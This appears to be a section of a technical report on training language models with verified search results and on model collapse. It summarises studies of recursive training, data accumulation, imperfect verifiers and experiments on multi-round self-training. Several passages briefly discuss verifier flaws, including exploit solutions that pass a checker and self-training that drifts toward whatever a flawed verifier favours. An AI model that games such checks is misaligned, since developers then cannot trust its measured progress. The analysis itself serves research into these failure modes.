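Evolutionary search keeps partial progress, so it can reach solutions like the one in the earlier example. That solution needs 15 edits, and a single attempt gets them all right about three times in 10^20. If the threshold of 35 successful groups applied here, reinforcement learning on complete solutions would need about 10^21 attempts to have an even chance of learning it. The solution is also outside the base model's coverage at any realistic value of k.

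Training a model to write the finished program therefore does more than sharpen, since the model almost never produced that program in one attempt. The process resembles distillation in which the teacher is the same model plus a verifier. Results from Wu and colleagues give some support for expecting this kind of training to broaden coverage. With the same starting model and the same problems, supervised fine-tuning kept or raised pass@256 on all six tests, while reinforcement learning lowered it on four. However, the fine-tuning examples did not come from evolutionary search.

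Training on individual edits is sharpening, because the model already makes each one 5% of the time. But if training raised the chance of each edit to 80%, the chance of making all 15 in one attempt would be 0.8^15, or 3.5%, and pass@256 would rise from almost zero to almost one. Sharpening each edit can therefore lead to complete solutions that the model almost never produced before. ThetaEvolve's restart test is consistent with this, since training helped when attempts began from evolved programs but not when they all began from the initial one.

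AlphaProof is the best evidence that training on verified answers can add new ability in practice. Its final network needed only a little search to solve problems that earlier versions couldn't solve with far more. SOAR gives weaker support. Its original model did not catch up with the trained one when given extra attempts. If training had only made the model more likely to produce answers it could already find, those attempts should have closed much of the gap. But SOAR had to pick its answers by a vote, so its scores don't cleanly measure how many problems each model could solve in at least one attempt.

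A model could also memorise what the search found. To test for this, researchers could train one copy of a model on search results and another on the same number of correct answers from plain sampling, then compare their pass@k on new problems at large k. None of the evolutionary-search experiments described earlier makes this comparison. SOAR's ablations come closest, but they measure accuracy on the training puzzles.

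### OpenAI's mathematical results

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released new results on open problems in mathematics from an internal model. The company gave the model about 4,000 problems and released 722 papers in 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that each result took, on average, roughly as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's most intensive service. It also provides computer-checkable Lean versions of many of the proofs. Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026).

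These results show that a model can solve problems whose solutions nobody had published. Memorised answers can't explain them, though they might explain some of Qwen's gains on MATH-500, and a proof checker would reject a lucky guess. Most of the results also required no separate evolutionary search around the model, although in three hours of computation the model could try and discard many ideas within a single run.

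These results do not show where the model's ability came from, and OpenAI's announcement doesn't describe how the model was trained. Better pretraining, RLVR on a huge supply of problems, distillation from search and more computation per problem could each have contributed. A solution that is new to mathematics can also be within the base model's coverage, if that model would have found it in a million tries. OpenAI could investigate this by giving the base model far more attempts at the same problems, with Lean checking the proofs. If the base model still failed, the next step would be to retrain it without the search data, if any was used.

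## Model collapse and how verification changes it

If each version of AlphaEvolve helped train the model behind the next, each generation would learn partly from the previous one's output. Small losses could add up across generations and lead to model collapse. Most early work on model collapse studied models trained on model output without a verifier.

### How rare cases disappear

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) describe two stages of model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. In early collapse, a model loses rare cases, and by late collapse its output has little variety and hardly resembles the original data. They trace this to three kinds of error that build up over successive generations of models. A finite sample can miss rare cases. The model may be unable to represent the data, as when someone fits a single bell curve to data with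 two peaks. The training procedure can also introduce its own biases, even with unlimited data.

Sampling error is enough to cause collapse. Suppose 1% of the solutions to a problem use an unusual method, and a model reproduces the proportions in its training data exactly. If it writes 100 solutions to train the next model, the chance that none of them uses the unusual method is 0.99^100, or about 37%. In that case, the next model gives the method a probability of zero, and the method can't come back. If the method survives, its share has probably changed, and the next sample starts from the new share. Shumailov and colleagues show that this process always ends with only one method left. Each method's chance of being the last one equals its original share, so the unusual method has a 1% chance.

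The same thing happens to a normal distribution. Draw n numbers from it, fit a new normal distribution to them, draw n numbers from that, and repeat. Fitting by maximum likelihood means choosing the mean and variance that make the sample most probable. The fitted variance is slightly too small on average, because the numbers lie closer to their own mean than to the true one. Each round multiplies the expected variance by (n − 1)/n, so after k rounds it is

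σ² · ((n − 1)/n)^k

With n = 100 and k = 100, about 37% of the original variance remains.

That is an average over many runs, and a typical run does worse. A few runs keep a large variance and pull the average up, while the median run keeps only about 13% of its original variance. Statisticians often correct the estimate by dividing by n − 1 instead of n. With this correction, the expected variance stays at its original value, but the median run still falls to about 36% after 100 rounds. The theorem by Shumailov and colleagues uses the corrected estimate and shows that the variance goes to zero with probability 1. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues for judging collapse by single runs, since a developer trains one sequence of models and can't average over many.

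The fitted mean also moves by a random amount each round, with no tendency to return to the true mean. After 100 rounds of 100 numbers each, using the corrected estimate, its average squared distance from the true mean equals the original variance.

### A language model that trains on its own text

To test the idea on language, Shumailov and colleagues took OPT-125m, a small model from Meta with 125 million parameters, and fine-tuned it on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64 tokens. This gave an artificial dataset as large as the original. They fine-tuned the next model on that dataset and repeated the process with each new model. They ran the whole experiment five times.

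The researchers measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. Fine-tuning on the real articles lowered the model's perplexity from 115 to 34. A perplexity of 34 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. Later generations, trained on no real articles, still learned part of the task but lost some of this improvement. When the researchers mixed in a random 10% of the original data at each generation, the models lost only a little of it.

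Later models wrote more passages to which the first model assigned high probability, but also some that the first model would never have produced. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. Penalising repetition made later models perform even worse.

Part of the narrowing probably came from generating text with beam search, which followed the five most probable continuations and so avoided unlikely text. Random sampling would lose rare cases more slowly.

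### Replacing data or adding to it

In these experiments, each generation's data replaced all or most of the earlier data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that developers usually keep their old data and add to it. They trained small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on TinyStories, a set of children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each new model was trained from scratch. The error on test stories rose with every generation when new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to the old ones.

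Accumulating data also enlarges the training set, so Gerstgrasser and colleagues tried replacing the data with an equally large set of purely synthetic stories. The models still got worse, though more slowly. Keeping the original data therefore matters, as does the size of the training set.

Their mathematical result concerns linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of d inputs. Each round adds T examples whose labels contain random noise with variance σ², and the labels after the first round come from an earlier fitted model. After k models, the expected test error is

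- σ²d / (T − d − 1) · k if each round's data replaces the last
- σ²d / (T − d − 1) · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/k²) if the data accumulates

The sum in the second formula never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, because the data from round i makes up only 1/i of the training set when it arrives. Its noise therefore shifts the fitted weights 1/i as much and adds 1/i² as much to the squared error. The table shows the error as a multiple of the first model's. The middle column is for purely synthetic data that grows by T examples per round, where the error rises roughly as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k.

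| Models fitted | Data replaced | Growing synthetic data only | Data accumulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.28 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |

This result eases the concern about collapse, but the models still don't improve. After 100 rounds, the last model has 100 times as much data as the first, yet its error is 63% higher. The same amount of real data would have cut the error to about a hundredth of the first model's. Unfiltered synthetic labels add only noise to the information earlier models already had.

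Accumulation does not always work this well. Image models that Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained on celebrity faces still got slowly worse and stopped drawing details such as glasses. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites a proof by Barzilai and Shamir that accumulation needs certain regularity conditions to prevent collapse.

### When a small share of bad data stops progress

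Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, ask whether more data keeps improving a model if a fixed share of it is synthetic. For linear regression with n examples and d inputs, where n is much larger than d, the test error is approximately

σ² · d/n + s² · c²

Here s is the share of the data that is synthetic, and c² is the average squared difference between the synthetic and true labels, ignoring noise. The first part shrinks as the dataset size n grows, but the second doesn't change, so the total can't fall below it.

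"Strong Model Collapse" concludes that as little as 1% synthetic data can cause collapse, meaning that larger datasets eventually stop helping. However, the level at which the error stops falling can be very low. With d = 100, σ² = 1, c² = 1 and 1% synthetic data, this floor is 0.0001, and the part of the error that shrinks with more data doesn't fall to that level until there are a million examples. With 10% synthetic data, the floor is 0.01, and 10,000 examples are enough to reach it. Giving the synthetic examples less weight doesn't solve the problem, because the best weight approaches zero as the dataset grows.

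Their experiment with a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model on children's stories is less conclusive than the theory. Moderate amounts of synthetic text slowed the improvement from additional data, and they expect the plateau to follow but did not observe it. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) reports larger experiments with a single round of synthetic data. Mixing in model-rephrased web text did not worsen performance at any scale tested, but mixing in textbook-style text that a model had written from scratch often did. Rephrased text keeps much of the content of its human source, so its c² is probably smaller.

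The results on accumulation and on bad data are compatible because error can stay bounded without falling. For training on search results, the most important term in the formula is c². If the verifier guarantees correct labels, c² is zero and the error floor disappears, however large the share of synthetic data.

### Eight meanings of one term

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, read 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions. Some require error to grow without limit, while others count any increase in error. Other definitions concern the loss of variety, rare cases or whole categories, the appearance of invented data, or a change in how much additional data helps.

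The same result can therefore count as collapse in one paper and not in another. In an experiment on generating faces, the error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers called this collapse, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues took the levelling-off as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues also note that in the normal-distribution example, the expected distance from the original grows without limit because the mean drifts, though readers might attribute this growth to the vanishing variance.

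They consider a catastrophic decline unlikely for models pretrained on the web, since nobody deletes the old data. They also calculate that the number of generations before all variety disappears is proportional to the number of training examples, so with a dataset the size of the web it would take trillions of generations. But they expect models to lose some rare cases, and they can't tell how many or how quickly. Two of the four also worked on *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, so the paper is not an independent assessment of that debate.

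Their argument applies less well to repeated self-training after pretraining. A developer may keep only 50 solutions to a problem in each round and train each model on the latest round alone. Both practices are much closer to the conditions in which researchers have seen collapse.

### How good a verifier has to be

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, derive a condition under which an imperfect verifier is good enough. A model assigns one of two labels to each example, and a share e of its labels is wrong. The verifier keeps a share φ of the correct labels and a share ψ of the wrong ones. With unlimited data, a new model trained on the accepted labels becomes perfectly accurate if

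e < 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

and gets everything wrong if e is above that value. Rearranging gives (1 − e) · φ > e · ψ, which means that the accepted data must contain more correct labels than wrong ones.

| Verifier | Correct labels kept | Wrong labels kept | Highest tolerable error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| weak | 90% | 30% | 75% |
| strong | 95% | 1% | 99.0% |
| perfect | 100% | 0% | 100% |

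The strong verifier in the table is enough when 98% of candidates are wrong but not when 99.9% are, which matches the earlier calculation of how many accepted solutions are correct.

The sudden switch from perfect to useless depends on having only two labels, which makes all wrong labels for an example the same. Wrong programs usually differ from each other, so a model may learn the correct pattern even if fewer than half of the programs are correct. Exploits are an exception because the same wrong solution recurs.

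Feng and colleagues tested the condition on a small transformer that predicts the eigenvalues of 5 × 5 matrices, which a standard algorithm can compute exactly. When the model gave one answer per matrix, the answer was within 1% of the truth for 20.2% of matrices. With 50 candidate answers per matrix, at least one was that close for 60.4% of matrices. Choosing the candidate to which the model assigned the highest probability gave only 19.2%, so the model often produced a good answer that its own probabilities did not identify.

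New models trained on up to 10 million of the first model's unfiltered answers did worse than the first model, which had learned from 200,000 correct examples. With a perfect verifier, accuracy nearly doubled. Noisy verifiers also helped. The new model beat the first one once the threshold in the formula reached about 0.65, which corresponds to a verifier that accepts every good answer and about 54% of the bad ones. By that calculation, only about a third of the accepted answers were good. The theory's prediction of about 0.8 was too pessimistic here, perhaps because training on slightly inaccurate eigenvalues still helps.

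A second experiment shows that a better model is not always a better verifier. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 on an eighth of a set of news articles with human summaries, then used it to summarise all the articles. Training on the eighth of its summaries closest to the human ones produced a model that beat one trained on the complete human set. Training on the summaries to which Llama-2 assigned the highest probability also improved on the original model. Selecting with Llama-3, which wrote better summaries, was no better than choosing at random. They suggest that a model's own selection favours examples that are easy to learn, and that the additional articles added new information even though the summaries did not.

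### Where repeated verification leads

One round of filtering can improve a model even if the verifier is slightly wrong. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines many rounds of filtering, again with linear regression. The verifier has its own estimate of the true weights, which the paper calls its knowledge center, and accepts a synthetic example if the label is close enough to what that estimate predicts.

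In a single round, filtering removes many of the labels that reflect the first model's random errors, which reduces variance. It also pulls the new model towards the verifier's estimate, which introduces bias if that estimate is wrong. The round helps if the reduction in variance outweighs the bias.

Over many rounds, the pull accumulates. Yi and colleagues prove that, if the amount of verified data keeps growing, the model converges to the verifier's estimate. Suppose that the true value of a weight is 0, the verifier's estimate is 0.3 and the model starts at −1. If each round closes 20% of the remaining gap to the verifier, and sampling noise is negligible, the model moves as follows:

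| Round | Model's estimate | Distance from the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | −0.37 | 0.37 |
| 7 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 20 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

The model comes close to the truth before settling at the verifier's error. A developer who measured progress with the same verifier would see improvement in every round. A stricter verifier brings the model to the same endpoint sooner. A model that started at 0.1 would get worse from the first round, so a verifier that helps a weak model may harm a strong one.

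Without a verifier, nothing pulls the model anywhere. More synthetic data then reduces the random drift but can't produce sustained improvement.

Yi and colleagues saw a similar pattern with a model that draws handwritten digits. The model started with 500 real images, and in each of 40 rounds a verifier kept the most realistic 10% of its drawings. With a verifier trained on 60,000 real images, the measured distance between the model's drawings and real images fell to 21.17, compared with 17.56 for a model trained directly on all 60,000. With weaker verifiers, the drawings improved at first but soon levelled off or got worse. Without a verifier, they degenerated. Most of the gain must have come from the 59,500 images that were used to train the verifier but never shown to the model.

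They also fine-tuned a language model with 135 million parameters to summarise news. In each of 15 rounds, they compared its summaries with human ones and selected the best eighth. The scores rose in the early rounds and then stabilised. Without filtering, the scores fluctuated around their starting point, so the verifier improved the results here but wasn't needed to prevent a collapse.

### A perfect verifier still changes the data

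A verifier that judges every answer correctly can still distort the data, because filtering changes which questions remain. In *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, Sheen and Zhou (2026) study an exact verifier that accepts a synthetic label if it lies within a fixed distance of the true value. They find that a stricter limit doesn't always give a better model, and that adding random noise to the model's answers can help.

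Suppose a model's answers to a question average 10, the true answer is 12, and the verifier accepts anything between 11 and 13. If the standard deviation of the model's answers is 0.1, practically none will pass. The accepted data will consist of questions that the model already answers well, and training on them will leave its mistakes in place. If the standard deviation is 3, about 21% of its answers to this question will pass, and training on those will correct the model. If it is 30, fewer than 3% will pass, and most of the computation will be wasted.

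Sheen and Zhou compare this noise to the sampling temperature of a language model, which controls how much its answers vary. They show that when the noise is small and the model's initial errors are large, strict verification hardly reduces those errors. When the noise is large compared with the verifier's limit and enough samples pass, training can remove most of the initial error. The error then shrinks by a constant factor with each round.

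The benefit is smaller if training updates only some of the weights, as many methods do to save computing resources. Errors in the frozen weights still affect which examples pass and how the other weights adjust. Tightening the limit also leaves fewer examples, so the error can fall at first and then rise.

Rejection sampling favours solved cases in the same way. If a model solves one problem in 90% of attempts and another in 10%, the easy problem supplies nine times as many accepted answers. Yi and colleagues avoided a similar imbalance by selecting the best drawings separately for each digit, because the easiest digits to draw would otherwise have dominated. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) analyses a more severe version, in which an organisation selects synthetic data by comparing it with its own narrow dataset. The selection removes variety that later rounds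 need and leads to collapse.

### What happened over several rounds

The clearest warning comes from a model that trained on its own code. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) reports five rounds of self-training with Code Llama-7B. The table shows the percentage of simple programming exercises in HumanEval that it solved:

| Filter | Before training | Round 1 | Round 3 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
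| none | 45.1 | 29.3 | 15.2 | 4.9 |
| code must compile | 45.1 | 14.6 | 7.9 | 10.4 |
| quality filter | 45.1 | 22.0 | 14.6 | 9.8 |

On the harder problems of LiveCodeBench, the score fell from 23.8% to less than 1% with all three. Code can compile and still do the wrong thing, so a compiler provides little of the information that tests would. But much of the damage occurred in the first round, before errors could build up over generations, so something about the training itself, such as the choice of prompts or the format of the examples, was probably harmful too.

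Starting each round from the original weights, as SOAR and EvoTune do, limits the damage because errors can pass from one round to the next only through the text. *Break Step* (2026) describes self-training with models of 1 to 4 billion parameters, in which each generation fine-tunes a fresh copy of the base model on the better half of 4,200 continuations. The vocabulary still became less varied, at very different speeds for different models, so a result from one model may be of little use in predicting how another will behave.

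Rounds with a stronger verifier have gone better. SOAR kept improving from round to round, although its programs for solved puzzles became less varied. Formal Disco is the main example of variety increasing. Poesia and colleagues had a Qwen model repeatedly write verified programs and learn from them, and they explicitly rewarded an even spread over chosen features of the programs. Over the rounds, the model succeeded more often and its programs became more diverse in those features.

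The programs also grew longer. In Dafny, the median length of a program's largest routine rose from 13 lines in the original collection, which Claude wrote, to 21 in the last round, and the longest routine grew from 95 lines to 154. This is only partial evidence against collapse, because size was one of the features the system tried to vary and longer programs need not contain new ideas. It does show that a model can train on its own verified output for several rounds without its programs becoming uniform in every respect.

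### Repeated rounds of search and training

In a loop of search and training, running the programs adds information that the model doesn't have. When AlphaEvolve tests a new way to pack circles, it calculates the sum of the radii rather than relying on the model's assessment of its own work. This is the main difference from the experiments of Shumailov and colleagues, where nothing outside the model corrected its text.

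The theory of Yi and colleagues suggests that if the verifier had a flaw, each round would move the model further towards whatever the verifier favours, including exploits. The next search would then start with a model that finds those exploits more easily. Accumulating data would not help, because it would keep the bad examples along with the good ones. A developer who found the flaw would have to repair the verifier and run it on the data from every earlier round.

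Training data can lose variety even with a flawless verifier, which rules out wrong solutions but doesn't preserve the proportions of the correct ones. Suppose 3% of the accepted solutions to a problem use a rare method, and the developer keeps a random selection for training. The chance that the selection misses the rare method is 22% if it contains 50 solutions and 89% if it contains four. If later models learned only from these selections, the argument of Shumailov and colleagues would apply within the set of correct solutions, and one method would eventually replace the others. Choosing the highest-scoring solutions would speed this up, as would RLVR's tendency to reinforce the most common successful method.

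AlphaEvolve's database keeps different kinds of programs during a search, but that variety is lost if only the best program from each run enters the training data. A developer could instead include some of the best programs from each cell of the database, along with human-written data and the verified data from earlier rounds. Formal Disco's results suggest that measuring variety and rewarding it directly also helps, at least for features that a program can count.

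New problems also add outside information, as the additional articles did in Feng's experiment, and so do other models. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) argues for using several different models, as SOAR did when it pooled data from five. However, *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) finds that adding models isn't always safer when they train on each other's output. A model can remain stable on synthetic data alone if all of it comes from stable sources, but one unstable source can cause collapse in the models that learn from it, even indirectly.

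None of these experiments repeats the full cycle, in which a general-purpose model learns from evolutionary search and then runs the next search. SOAR comes closest, with six rounds on one type of puzzle. A longer test would need a second verifier that plays no part in selecting the data, because the first one's bias won't show up in its own scores. It would also need to count how many distinct methods the model uses after each round, since accuracy can keep rising while rare methods disappear.
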